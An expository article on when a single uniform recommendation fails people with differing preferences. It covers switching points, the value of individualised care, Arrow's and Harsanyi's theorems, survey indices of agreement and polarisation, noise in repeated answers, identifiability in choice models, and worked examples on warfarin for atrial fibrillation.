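# Whether one recommendation can serve people with different preferences

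## When different preferences call for different advice

A uniform recommendation gives everyone in a population the same advice or rule. Examples include medical guidelines, default pension portfolios, and an AI assistant trained on the pooled ratings of many people. The people affected often want different things. When they differ despite having the same facts and facing the same risks, this is called preference heterogeneity. An adviser can respond with individualised elicitation, which means finding out each person's preferences and advising them accordingly.

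Asking people about their preferences takes time, and people misunderstand questions. Some decisions, such as the size of an army, also have a single outcome however many people the government consults. So it helps to know how much people lose when everyone gets the same advice. A formula gives this loss, which can be zero even when people disagree a great deal.

### Facts, beliefs and preferences

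Two patients with the same diagnosis may need different treatment because of medical differences, such as a higher risk of stroke or kidneys that clear a drug slowly. Olchanski, Cohen and colleagues (2015) studied this kind of tailoring, in which a statistical model predicts each patient's risk and the doctor uses the prediction to decide whom to treat, instead of treating everyone or no one. A doctor can do this from the patient's chart, without asking what the patient wants.

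People may also choose differently because they believe different things. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, describe two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel at dawn, though either may back out. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and dying at −5, so each will fight only if he puts his own chance of winning above five in six, and they cannot both be right. They agree to fight only because their conflicting beliefs offset their conflicting tastes. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, note that tastes cannot be wrong, while incompatible beliefs may mean that somebody is mistaken. A mistaken person needs information, because advice based on a duellist's mistaken belief would lead him to fight.

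A decision is preference-sensitive when people who know and believe the same medical or financial facts rightly choose differently because their preferences differ. In *Individualized Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, Ioannidis and Garber (2011) compare two operations that each cost $50,000. They measure the results in quality-adjusted life years, each equal to one year in the best possible health. The milder operation brings 2.1 such years of benefit and 0.1 of harm from a manageable complication. The aggressive one brings 2.3 of benefit and an average of 0.3 of harm, because 1% of patients die in surgery and lose 30 years while the other 99% suffer no harm. The net gain is 2.0 years either way. A patient who especially fears dying in surgery can reasonably choose the milder operation, while one who cares only about the average has no reason to prefer it.

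In practice the three sources are mixed. Someone who turns down the aggressive operation may dread a 1% chance of death, or may think the chance is 10%. Asking "which operation do you want?" cannot distinguish these reasons. It works better to ask how bad each outcome would be for them and take the probabilities from clinical evidence.

### Switching points

Preferences vary by degree, but advice is usually a choice among a few options. The switching point is the strength of preference at which a person's best option changes.

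Consider a patient who may or may not have a disease, and a treatment that helps the sick and harms the healthy. Let B be the utility that a sick person gains from treatment, where utility is a number for how good an outcome is by that person's own preferences, and let H be the utility that a healthy person loses by it. The patient should accept treatment once the probability of disease passes a threshold t. *The continuous net benefit*, a paper on judging medical prediction models, uses the standard formula for it:

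(1 − t) / t = B / H

A patient for whom B is 12 times H should accept treatment at any risk above 1 in 13, or about 8%. A patient for whom B is only 4 times H should wait until the risk exceeds 1 in 5.

If both patients have a 10% risk, the switching point is a ratio of 9, which falls between their two ratios, so any uniform recommendation is wrong for one of them. At a 30% risk both should accept, and at a 5% risk both should decline. The patients disagree by a factor of three about how the benefit compares with the harm at all three risks, but the disagreement changes what a doctor should tell them only when the risk is 10%.

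Different preferences call for different advice only if they fall on both sides of the switching point, where the better option changes. A survey finding that patients vary enormously in how they weigh benefit against harm is weak evidence for individual advice until someone works out where this point lies. Indices of diversity don't account for the switching point because they measure only how widely answers spread.

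### What individual advice is worth

The value of individualising is the average gain from giving each person their own best option instead of the best single option for all. In symbols:

V = E[max over options of U] − max over options of E[U]

U is a person's utility from an option, and E is the average over the population. The first term is the average utility when each person gets their own best option, and the second is the average utility when everyone gets the single option with the highest average. V, the first term minus the second, is never negative, because nobody does worse with their own best option than with the shared one.

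In *Value of Information on Preference Heterogeneity and Individualized Care* (2007), Basu and Meltzer introduced this quantity to medicine as the "expected value of individualized care" and estimated it at about $70 million a year for 65-year-old prostate cancer patients in the United States.

An example with round numbers shows how it behaves. Of 100 people, 70 gain 2 units from having option A instead of B, and 30 gain 4 units from having B instead of A. Counting each person's worse option as zero, the totals are:

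| Policy | The 70 who prefer A | The 30 who prefer B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for everyone | 140 | 0 | 140 |
| B for everyone | 0 | 120 | 120 |
| Each person's own best option | 140 | 120 | 260 |

Giving everyone A yields 20 units more than giving everyone B, so a panel that must choose one option should choose A. Asking people what they prefer and giving each person their best option adds another 120 units, or 1.2 per person, which is six times the gain from choosing A over B.

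That figure assumes the adviser can tell the two groups apart without error. Suppose instead that a questionnaire misclassifies a share e of each group, and those people get the wrong option. The total drops to 260(1 − e), and the gain over A for everyone to 120 − 260e. The gain is 94 units with 10% errors, 42 with 30%, and zero at about 46%, even if the questionnaire costs nothing. If it costs the equivalent of half a unit per person, the gain reaches zero at 27%.

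Tossing a coin for each person yields 130 units on average, which is less than recommending A to everyone, so the break-even error rate is below 50%. An adviser whose questionnaire is wrong more often than the break-even rate should ignore the answers and recommend A.

Real estimates show that the theoretical gain can be much larger than the usable one. *The Role of the Expected Value of Individualized Care in Cost-Effectiveness Analyses* (2012) applies the formula to glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. The total value of individualising was €580 per patient, but the characteristics that doctors know when they choose a treatment had minimal impact. A test that predicted how fast the disease would progress could be worthwhile only if it cost less than €130 per patient. These were differences of fact, but the same arithmetic applies to preferences, so V is the most anyone should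 spend on finding out what patients prefer. The paper finds the measure most informative when it is close to zero. This makes sense because a value near zero shows there is little to gain from finding out, while a high value only justifies looking further.

Individualising advice can easily gain nothing, even when preferences differ widely. If 50 people prefer A by 1 unit and another 50 prefer it by 9, the two halves are 8 units apart, further than the two groups in the table, which are 6 apart. Yet recommending A to everyone gives each person their best option. The gain can also be small when preferences fall on both sides of the switching point. If 50 people prefer A by 0.1 units and 50 prefer B by the same amount, they lose an average of 0.05 units each under a uniform recommendation.

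### Divisible and indivisible decisions

So far each person could have their own option, but some choices have to be shared. Friedman (1962) contrasts the two cases in *Capitalism and Freedom*. In a market, each man can, in effect, vote for the colour of tie he wants and get it, whatever colour the majority prefers. Two citizens, however, cannot have different amounts of national defence. They can discuss and vote, Friedman wrote, but "having decided, we must conform."

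The choice of a tie is divisible because each person can wear a different one, whereas a defence budget is indivisible because it has a single outcome for everybody. If A and B in the table were defence budgets, the 120 units would be unattainable. Even if a perfect questionnaire helped the government pick A, 30 people would still lose 4 units each.

Friedman concluded that the market should handle as many issues as it can, because each further issue that people must settle jointly strains the ties between them. Readers can use this distinction between joint decisions and those left to the market without sharing his enthusiasm for markets. He also thought that the required majority should rise with the strength of the minority's feelings, which would let intensity count in a system that records only votes.

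Many decisions are neither purely individual, like choosing a tie, nor purely collective, like maintaining an army. A flu vaccine is given to one person but also protects the people that person meets. For this reason, Ioannidis and Garber regard individualised analysis as directly meaningful only when an intervention is given to a single person and affects no one else. Modernising a hospital's critical care unit doesn't meet the first of these conditions, because the hospital does it for all its patients or for none.

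Public services that serve one town are another intermediate case. The economist Wallace Oates proved the main result about them, the decentralisation theorem, in 1972. It concerns a public good that benefits only the residents of the jurisdiction that provides it, and that costs the same whether central or local government supplies it. Under those conditions, having each local government provide the best level for its own residents is at least as efficient as having the central government provide any uniform level everywhere. *A Decentralization Theorem of Taxation* (Lipatov and Weichenrieder, 2016) summarises the conditions as no spillovers and no economies of scale. The formula for V follows the same logic, with one resident in each jurisdiction.

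The comparison is with a *uniform* central policy, but a well-informed central government could in principle vary its services from place to place. Oates (2002), in *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism*, granted this but thought it unlikely. Central agencies have trouble learning what people in each locality want, and political pressure for equal treatment makes it hard to give some areas more than others, even where that would be efficient.

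The gain from decentralisation depends on who lives where. If the 100 people from the table live in two towns of 50, each with 35 who prefer A and 15 who prefer B, both towns choose A and local choice gains nothing. If instead one town has 50 who prefer A, and the other has the remaining 20 and all 30 who prefer B, the second town chooses B. The total rises from 140 to 220, so local choice captures 80 of the 120 units. Economists once expected people to move to towns that suit them, but the evidence is mixed. Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart (2024), in *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century*, cite studies that found some sorting, and one by Rhode and Strumpf that found communities grew more alike over time.

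The theorem's conditions fail often enough to matter. If people from neighbouring towns use a town's parks but the town counts only its own residents' benefit, it will build too few. Agrawal and colleagues describe a model by Besley and Coate in which the benefit of tailoring services to each town outweighs this loss when spillovers are weak, but central provision is better when they are strong. Tax competition also leads towns to underfund their services, because they keep taxes on mobile capital low for fear of driving it away. Local choice can still be better if the towns' preferences differ enough. Shani and Reingewertz (2025) add economies of scale, which favour central provision, and show that a regional tier of government can absorb some spillovers between towns.

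### Why pooling preferences needs value judgements

An indivisible decision needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one ranking, value or choice. Majority voting is the familiar one, but it can fail to produce a winner with as few as three people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the classic case. One person ranks three options A, B, C; another ranks them B, C, A; and the third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so every option loses to another by majority vote.

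Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 whether some other rule would do better. He allowed rules to use only each person's ranking, because he saw no sense in adding one person's utility to another's, and he set five conditions:

- The rule must work for any combination of individual rankings.
- The result must itself be a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the collective ranking must agree.
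- No single person's strict preferences may prevail in every case.
- The collective ranking of two options must depend only on how people rank those two.

Arrow proved that with more than two options no rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting does not guarantee a ranking. The Borda count, which awards points for each place in a person's ranking, fails the last condition. Sometimes dropping the first condition does little harm. If the options lie along a line, as tax rates do, and each person likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite, majority voting produces no cycles. Arrow called his conditions "value judgments" and accepted that a good rule need not always satisfy every one.

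The theorem does not apply when there are only two options, but rankings still leave out how much each person gains. If the table instead had 65 people who gain 2 units from A and 35 who gain 4 from B, A would win the vote 65 to 35, but B would produce the larger total gain, 140 units against 130.

John Harsanyi's aggregation theorem of 1955 lets strength of preference in, by way of choices under risk. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states it for a fixed population and lotteries over outcomes, with three assumptions. Each individual's ranking of the lotteries obeys the axioms of expected utility theory, meaning that the person ranks them as if by a probability-weighted average of utilities. The overall ranking obeys the same axioms. And if one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and better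 overall if it is better for someone. It follows that the overall ranking is a weighted sum of individual utilities:

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Gilboa and colleagues point out in their 2004 paper that the set-up also assumes everyone faces the same lotteries and so agrees on the probabilities, which excludes the duellists.

The theorem does not determine the weights. A person's choices among lotteries fix their utility scale only up to the choice of a zero and a unit, as with temperature, so they don't show whether one person's unit is larger than another's. The online essay *Harsanyi’s simple “proof” of utilitarianism* points out that equal weights need a separate assumption, though Harsanyi himself thought he could do without one. In the original example, A for everyone wins by 140 to 120 if all units count equally, but B wins if a unit for the minority counts more than seven sixths of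 a unit for the majority. Another common convention rescales each person's utilities so that their best option scores 1 and their worst scores 0. A then wins by 70 to 30, because with only two options this convention makes the sum equivalent to a majority vote.

Critics have also attacked the assumptions and Harsanyi's reading of the result. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) report Amartya Sen's complaint that the theorems have little to do with social ethics. Sen and John Weymark argued that a number derived from someone's gambles need not measure how well that person's life goes. Greaves answers that "well-being" had no single precise scale before decision theory supplied one, so the dispute is largely about words.

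The objection from equality seems harder to answer. One coin toss might give two people either both a good outcome or both a bad one, while another gives the good outcome to one of them and the bad outcome to the other. Each person has an even chance of the good outcome in either toss, so Harsanyi's assumptions require society to be indifferent between the two tosses. Anyone who values equality for its own sake will reject that indifference, because the second toss is certain to produce inequality.

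This problem is smaller when the decision is divisible. Giving A to the 70 and B to the 30 is best under any positive weights, because nobody does worse than they would if everyone got A or everyone got B. The weights matter again if the questionnaire misclassifies some people, because using it then hurts some people while helping others. If a gain or loss to the minority counts half as much as an equal one to the majority, asking stops being worthwhile at an error rate of 30% instead of 46%.

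## Measuring differences from questionnaire answers

In the examples so far, we assumed we knew how many people prefer each option and by how much. In practice, researchers have to estimate both from questionnaires, and very different populations can give the same answers.

### Agreement between rankings

Rankings are a good place to start, because people use rating scales differently. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) gives the example of one user who rates three films 1, 4 and 7 out of 10 and another who rates the same films 7, 8 and 9. Both users rank the films in the same order.

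The standard measure of how far rankings coincide is the agreement index. For each pair of options, take the gap between the share of people who prefer one and the share who prefer the other. The index is the average gap over all pairs:

A = average over pairs {a, b} of |share preferring a − share preferring b|

Suppose 60 of 100 people rank three options abc, from best to worst, and the other 40 rank them bca. People split 60 to 40 between a and b, a gap of 0.2, and also between a and c. Everyone prefers b to c, a gap of 1. The index is the average of the three gaps, or about 0.47. It is 1 when everyone gives the same ranking and 0 when people split evenly on every pair.

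Two quite different populations can have the same score. In one, half the people rank the options abc and the other half cba. In the other, all six possible rankings are equally common. Both populations split 50 to 50 on every pair of options, so both score 0. But two leaflets, one recommending a and one recommending c, would suit everyone in the first population but not the third of the second population who like b best.

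Some earlier researchers used 1 − A to measure diversity, and others used it to measure polarisation. Faliszewski, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2023) argue in *Diversity, Agreement, and Polarization in Elections* that it measures only disagreement. Most of the other indices they examined from the literature generalised the agreement index, tracked it closely on their data, or could take only a few values. Replacing one of these indices with another would rarely have distinguished the camps from the even spread.

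### Looking for groups

Faliszewski and colleagues propose instead to sort people into groups and see how well the groups fit. To measure the distance between two rankings, they use the swap distance, which is the fewest swaps of neighbouring options needed to turn one ranking into the other. For example, abc is one swap from bac and three swaps from cba, the largest distance possible with three options.

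The next step is to find the central ranking, the one with the smallest average distance to everyone's answers. In the population with two camps, choosing abc puts half the people at distance 0 and half at distance 3, an average of 1.5. In the evenly spread population, the six rankings are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 swaps from abc, and the average is again 1.5.

If we allow two central rankings, we measure each person's distance to the nearer one. With abc and cba as the centres, the average distance for the two camps falls to 0. For the even spread, two of the six rankings match a centre and the other four are one swap away, so the average falls only to 4/6, or about 0.67.

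Both new indices build on this. Let d₁ be the average distance with one centre, d₂ with two, and so on, and let M be the largest possible swap distance, which equals the number of pairs of options. Then:

Polarisation = 2(d₁ − d₂) / M

Diversity = (d₁ + d₂/2 + d₃/3 + …) / M

Polarisation is high when adding a second centre brings people much closer to their nearest centre, and diversity is high when people remain far from their nearest centre even after several have been added.

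| Population | Agreement | Distance, one centre | Distance, two centres | Polarisation | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone ranks abc | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half abc, half cba | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| All six rankings equally common | 0 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.71 |

The agreement index A does not distinguish between the last two rows. When majority preferences contain no cycle, A equals 1 − 2d₁/M, so it depends only on d₁, the distance to a single centre shown in the first distance column.

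With three options, the contrast is still fairly weak. The even spread gets 0.56 for polarisation because every ranking in it has an exact opposite. Its score drops to 0.23 with eight options and to 0.02 with 500. This makes it hard to compare scores from questionnaires with different numbers of options, and the paper calls for a better way to normalise the diversity index.

The indices were tested on 292 elections with 8 candidates and 96 voters each. Computer models generated most of these elections, and the rest were samples of real rankings, including votes from a 2002 election in Dublin and a survey about sushi. Each index fell steadily as elections moved away from the extreme it should detect, and its correlation with that distance was stronger than −0.9. Finding the best centres exactly is infeasible for large problems, so the tests used approximations. A short questionnaire with five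 options doesn't need them, because there are only 120 possible rankings and a computer can try all 7,140 pairs of centres.

Many questionnaires ask people to tick every option they would accept instead of ranking them. *Agreement, Diversity, and Polarization Indices for Approval Elections* (Faliszewski, Mertlová and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to such answers. The obvious agreement index, the average gap between the share of people who tick an option and the share who don't, is badly misleading when people tick few options. If 60 people each tick a different one of 60 options, no two accept the same option, but the index is 0.97 because 59 of the 60 people left each option blank.

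The preferred index instead averages the correlation between two people's ticks over all pairs of people, so it is much less sensitive to how many options people tick. The same 60 people then score 0 for agreement and 0.97 for diversity. Polarisation becomes the rise in average agreement from the best possible split of people into two groups.

Most of the real elections in the study had very low polarisation and more diversity than agreement, though French presidential elections were relatively polarised. Votes on city budgets looked highly diverse. The study suggests this may be because most cities let residents approve only a few projects, in which case part of the apparent diversity comes from the ballot form rather than residents' preferences.

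### Telling real differences from noise

All these indices are accurate only if each answer reflects what the person wants. But people misread questions, change their minds, and pick at random when they don't care. Suppose 60% of people choose A over B when asked once. It may be that 60% firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B, that everyone wavers and picks A 60% of the time, or that 20% firmly prefer A and the other 80% have no preference and pick at random. Individual advice could help a lot in the first case, but it has no benefit in the other two, because A suits everyone at least as well as B.

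Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that one anonymous answer per person cannot distinguish lasting differences between people from variation in each person's own answers, however many people reply. They score A as +1 and B as −1, and define persistent disagreement, τ, as the variance of people's average answers. With a 60/40 split, τ could be anything from 0, if everyone has the same 60% chance of choosing A, to 0.96, if 60% of people always choose A and the rest always choose B.

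Asking the same people twice settles it:

τ = 2 × (rate at which two people disagree − rate at which one person's two answers disagree)

In all three populations, two people drawn at random disagree 48% of the time. In the population of firm camps, people never contradict themselves when asked again, so τ is 0.96. In the population of waverers, each person contradicts himself 48% of the time, so τ is 0. In the third population, where 80% of people answer by coin toss, second answers differ from first answers 40% of the time, and τ is 0.16. Repeating the question doesn't by itself show how many people have no preference, but adding a "no preference" box does. The paper confirms the theory only on simulated data.

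The formula assumes that only a lasting preference links a person's two answers. If someone remembers the first answer and repeats it to be consistent, their preference will seem more stable than it is. Experimenters can make this less likely by changing the presentation order, as Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues did in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024).

In that study, 52 people chose which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney, and saw some of the cases up to twenty times over two weeks. In one hard case, the first patient would gain five more years of life, while the second had waited two years longer and would be able to work more. The group's answers split 63 to 37, and individuals gave their own usual answer 86% of the time on average. If everyone had been equally consistent, at 86%, two answers from the same person would have differed 24% of the time, compared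 with 47% for answers from two different people. By the formula, about half of the disagreement was lasting.

People took longer when they answered against their usual choice, so haste doesn't seem to explain the wavering. They wavered most when the two patients ranked nearly equal by their own priorities. If this also holds for decisions about people's own lives, many people who waver would do about equally well with either option.

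*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger version with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated case 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case. Some of this was probably more than noise, because models fitted to each person's answers in each session agreed less the further apart the sessions were. Some participants also came to rely on fewer facts about the patients. A repeat on the same day therefore measures mostly noise, while one two weeks later also picks up real changes of mind. An adviser should ignore the noise but may want to follow a real change, particularly if it came from thinking harder about the question. However, the adviser can't tell from choices alone why somebody switched.

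Repeat answers are also hard to collect. Of the 1,410 people who took part, only 132 passed the attention checks and finished all five sessions, and those who stay may be unusually conscientious. Saravanan and colleagues suggest collecting repeat answers from a smaller subset of people. Liang (2016), in *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, instead looks for the smallest number of distinct preferences that leaves few answers unexplained, and treats the unexplained answers as error.

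### Models of choice

When options have several features, researchers often run a discrete choice experiment, in which people choose repeatedly between described options. A treatment might have a cost, a waiting time and a risk. The usual model treats a person's utility from an option as a weighted sum of its features plus random noise:

U = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + noise

Here each x is a feature and each β is the weight the person puts on it. The simplest version, conditional logit, gives everyone the same weights. Two common extensions let the weights differ between people. A mixed logit model draws each person's weights from a distribution, often bell-shaped, and estimates its mean and spread. A latent class model assumes a few groups, each with its own weights, and estimates the weights and the group sizes together without data on who belongs to which group. *Heterogeneity in general practitioners'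 preferences for quality improvement programs* recommends mixed logit when researchers expect preferences to vary greatly from person to person, and latent classes when they expect distinct groups of similar people.

Researchers have to choose the number of groups. *Preferences for TB treatment and support delivery models*, a study of tuberculosis patients in South Africa, compared models with two, three and four groups, using statistics that favour a close fit and penalise extra parameters. The groups in such a study are a convenient summary, and a different sample might well divide differently.

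*Prioritising health service innovation investments using public preferences* found three classes, with 54%, 34% and 12% of respondents. All three put a positive weight on new services for people with cancer (2.02, 0.65 and 1.71 respectively). The weight on services for people with mental health problems was 0.68 in the largest class, close to zero in the second and −0.62 in the smallest, so the largest and smallest classes wanted opposite things. The model with one set of weights for everybody put mental health at 0.31, which doesn't match any of the three classes.

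Noise also complicates these comparisons, because a logit model can only estimate weights relative to the amount of noise. Suppose two people both value one option 1 unit above another. A careful respondent might choose it 88% of the time and a careless one 62%. If a model assumes equal noise, its estimates will make the careless respondent appear to care less about everything. The study of health service innovation allowed for two noise levels, but this is unusual. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, a review of 28 choice experiments, found that 20 had examined differences in preferences and only one had examined differences in noise. Some of the reported differences in preferences may therefore be differences in how carefully people answered.

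The assumed shape of the distribution also matters. Let β now stand for a person's gain from having A instead of B, and suppose it has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If the distribution is bell-shaped, 16% of people prefer B, and they would gain an average of 0.53 units each from having it instead of A. The value of individualising is then about 0.08 units per person. But the same mean and standard deviation also fit a population in which 90% gain 1.33 units from A and 10% gain 2 units from B. Fewer people prefer B, yet the value of individualising is 0.2 units per person, more than twice as high. If researchers report only a mean and a standard deviation, an adviser can't tell how much individualising is worth.

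### Why pairs are not enough

McFadden and Train showed that mixed logit can approximate practically any model in which people choose the option with the highest utility, as Imai, Heydari and colleagues recount in *MixDPO* (2026). But this flexibility is of limited use if we can't tell from the answers which population gave them. Statisticians say that data identify a distribution when no other distribution would produce the same data, even with unlimited respondents.

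Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, show that choices between two options fail this test when each person answers only once. Suppose half the people have weights β and the other half have exactly the opposite weights, −β. Take any two options, and let x be the utility gap between them for the first half. The share of people who choose the first option is:

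½σ(x) + ½σ(−x) = ½

The function σ converts a utility gap into a probability of choosing an option. Because σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x), the choice probabilities of two equal halves with opposite utility gaps average to 50%. Every question therefore splits 50 to 50 however strongly people feel, just as it would if everyone tossed a coin.

Asking people for their favourite of three options removes the ambiguity. If the options sit at −1, 0 and 1 on some scale, and half the people have a weight of 2 and the other half −2, every pair still splits evenly. But only 12% of people pick the middle option as their favourite, compared with a third if everyone chooses at random. Asking for a favourite also separates the two populations that both scored 0 for agreement. Nobody picks b in the population divided between abc and cba, while a third of people do in the evenly spread one.

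The general result is a theorem that Fox and colleagues published in 2012, which Chidambaram and colleagues apply to the training of language models. One choice among three from each person is enough to identify the whole distribution of weights, given unlimited respondents and these conditions:

- Utility is a weighted sum of known features, with the noise that logit models assume.
- The distribution of weights does not have extremely heavy tails. Normal and uniform distributions both qualify.
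- The options vary enough in every feature, including by small amounts.
- The options a person sees are unrelated to that person's preferences. A clinic would violate this if it showed surgical options only to patients who were already inclined towards surgery.

Pairwise comparisons can also work if each person answers enough varied questions. The number needed grows with the number of features, so a health survey with five features can use pairs as long as it records who gave which answer. The models behind AI assistants have far too many features for this, and *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) notes that anonymous pairwise ratings of AI answers don't reveal even the average preference.

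Real questionnaires have a limited number of respondents, and the gain from offering three options instead of two may be modest in practice. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and let each user answer once. Models trained on choices among three options correctly predicted the preferences of each opposed personality 58% of the time, compared with 52% and 55% for models trained on pairs. Models trained with the personalities already known reached 76% and 77%.

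Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*. They used a different model, in which utilities follow a joint normal distribution and people who like one option may tend to like another. Pairwise choices are always consistent with infinitely many patterns of correlation, but choices among three options are consistent with only one. The number of answers needed grows roughly with the square of the number of options, so doubling the options roughly quadruples the answers.

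Both results depend on a model of utility. In *Partial Identification of Heterogeneity in Preference Orderings over Discrete Choices*, Sher, Fox and colleagues work with rankings and don't assume how utility depends on an option's features. People's choices from different menus then only partly identify the distribution of rankings, but they give upper and lower bounds on how common each ranking is. A researcher who doubts the model should report those bounds instead of a single estimate.

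### What a survey should report

Even a perfectly measured agreement index is a poor guide to whether a uniform recommendation fails. Suppose everyone ranks the same option first out of eight, and people order the other seven in every possible way, equally often. The index is only 0.25, yet recommending the favourite gives everyone their first choice. If instead 95 people rank three options a, b, c and 5 rank them c, b, a, the index is 0.9. Recommending a could still be disastrous for the five, because rankings don't show how much worse a is for them than c.

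The index gives every pair of options equal weight, although an adviser may only need to know about the top choice. Where a recommendation depends on a switching point, a survey should also report the share of people who would do better with another option and their average loss under the uniform recommendation. Multiplying these two figures gives the average value per person of individualising the recommendation.

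The share of answers beyond the switching point needs correcting for noise, which usually makes a minority look larger than it is. Suppose the observed share is 20%, and people change sides on 18% of repeated questions. A 10% chance of error in each answer would produce that rate of change. The true share is then 12.5%, since 90% of that group and 10% of everyone else would add up to the observed 20%. Repeating questions doesn't correct for low response or inconsistent methods, which both affect pension surveys and can bias the result even if every respondent is consistent.

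The share of people who lose from a single recommendation and the amount each of them loses are worth reporting separately, as well as their product. If 30% of people lose 0.1 units each, or 1% lose 3 units each, the average loss is 0.03 either way. In the first case, asking people about their preferences is probably not worth the time. In the second, an adviser has good reason to look for the few who lose a lot. But a question with a 10% error rate would wrongly flag about eleven people for every one it correctly identified, so the adviser should ask those flagged again before changing their recommendation.

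## Blood thinners and prostate cancer treatment

Researchers have tried to work out which side of the switching point each patient is on for two common decisions: whether to take a blood thinner for an irregular heartbeat, and how to treat prostate cancer that has not spread.

### Stroke or bleeding

In atrial fibrillation, the upper chambers of the heart beat irregularly. Blood can pool there and clot, and a clot that travels to the brain causes a stroke. People with the condition have about five times the usual risk of stroke, according to *Systematic Review of Patient Decision Aids for Stroke Prevention Therapy*. Anticoagulants, or blood thinners, reduce this risk by about 65% in suitable patients but also make major bleeding more likely. For decades the standard anticoagulant was warfarin, which requires regular blood tests and some care with food and alcohol. The main alternative was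 aspirin, which prevents fewer strokes.

A patient's age and medical history give a fair estimate of stroke risk but don't show how much bleeding the patient would accept to avoid a stroke, and doctors' own values are a poor guide. Devereaux, Fahey and colleagues asked physicians who treat atrial fibrillation, and people at high risk of developing it, how many extra bleeds they would accept among 100 patients taking warfarin for two years. The physicians would accept 10.3 on average, and the people at risk 17.4. Answers from the people at risk also varied a good deal, with a standard deviation of 7.1. If those answers roughly followed a bell curve, about one in six of these people set a limit no higher than the average physician's.

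### From a gamble to a recommendation

The standard gamble puts numbers on these values. An interviewer describes a health problem, such as the after-effects of a mild stroke, and asks the patient to imagine having it for life. The patient can either keep the problem or take an imaginary treatment that restores full health with probability p and otherwise causes immediate death. The interviewer varies p until the patient finds the two options equally good. If full health has a utility of 1 and death 0, the expected utility of the gamble is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, so p is also the utility of living with the problem. Someone who would accept at most a 30% risk of death to escape the problem gives it a utility of 0.7.

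*How patients with atrial fibrillation value different health outcomes* reports standard gambles with 57 patients. The median utility was 0.986 for taking warfarin under a GP's supervision, 0.880 for a major bleed, 0.675 for a mild stroke and 0 for a severe stroke. At least half the patients thought a severe stroke was no better than death, but others rated it high enough to raise the mean to 0.189. The mean for warfarin was 0.948, below the median, because a minority disliked the treatment far more than the rest.

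In a decision tree, each treatment is a branch that splits into its possible outcomes. The analyst multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability, adds up the results for each treatment, and recommends the one with the highest total.

Suppose 20% of untreated patients will have a stroke over some period. Warfarin cuts this to 7% but causes a major bleed in 10%, and the remaining 83% have only the nuisance of taking it. One patient gives a stroke a utility of 0.5, a bleed 0.88 and life on warfarin 0.986. The totals are:

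No warfarin: 0.20 × 0.5 + 0.80 × 1 = 0.900

Warfarin: 0.07 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.88 + 0.83 × 0.986 = 0.941

A second patient feels the same about strokes and bleeds but hates the blood tests, and rates life on warfarin at only 0.90. The next table compares the two patients at three levels of stroke risk. At all three levels, warfarin prevents 65% of strokes and causes bleeds in 10% of patients.

| Stroke risk without warfarin | No warfarin, either patient | Warfarin, first patient | Warfarin, second patient |
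|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.950 | 0.958 | 0.884 |
| 20% | 0.900 | 0.941 | 0.870 |
| 30% | 0.850 | 0.924 | 0.856 |

The first patient should take warfarin at all three levels of risk, and the second only at the highest. Their different feelings about blood tests are enough to change the recommendation because most patients never have a stroke or a bleed, while everyone on warfarin has to put up with taking it.

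This number is also hard to measure. At a 10% stroke risk, the switching point is a utility of 0.976 for life on warfarin, only 0.01 below the median in the interviews. A patient would have to distinguish a 1.4% risk of death from a 2.4% risk to end up reliably on the right side of the switching point. *How patients with atrial fibrillation value different health outcomes* recommends caution in using its values to advise individuals and suggests them as a starting point for exploring what a particular patient wants.

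Published analyses usually replace the one-step tree with a Markov model, which follows a patient from one period to the next. In each period the patient is in one state, such as well, disabled by a stroke, or dead, and has a known probability of moving to each of the others. Multiplying the expected time in each state by its utility and adding the results gives the patient's expected quality-adjusted life years.

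### Patients' values and the guidelines

In *The impact of patients' preferences on the treatment of atrial fibrillation* (2000), Joanne Protheroe and colleagues applied this method to general practice patients. Of 195 eligible patients aged 70 to 85, 97 took part. Based on their own values, 59 of them (61%) would do better with anticoagulation and 38 without it.

These results agreed poorly with clinical guidelines, with a kappa of 0.25 or less. Kappa is 0 when agreement is at the level expected by chance and 1 when it is perfect. A guideline that recommended warfarin to everyone would have matched the analysis for 61% of these patients and still scored 0, because it would not have distinguished between them. Actual prescriptions matched preferences no better. *Optimal long-term antithrombotic management of atrial fibrillation*, a review that describes the study, reports that 47% of patients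 whose analysis favoured warfarin were not getting it.

Half of the eligible patients did not take part, so the 61% may not hold for all of them. But other studies also found that many patients would decline. *Preference-based antithrombotic therapy in atrial fibrillation* (Man-Son-Hing, Gage and colleagues, 2005) reviewed eight studies with 890 patients. In six, fewer patients would take warfarin than guidelines recommended. The stroke risk at which people began to prefer warfarin to aspirin varied widely. If the stroke risk on aspirin was 1% a year, about half would prefer warfarin, and at 2% about two thirds would. A uniform recommendation would go against the preferences of about half the patients at the lower risk and at least about a third at the higher one.

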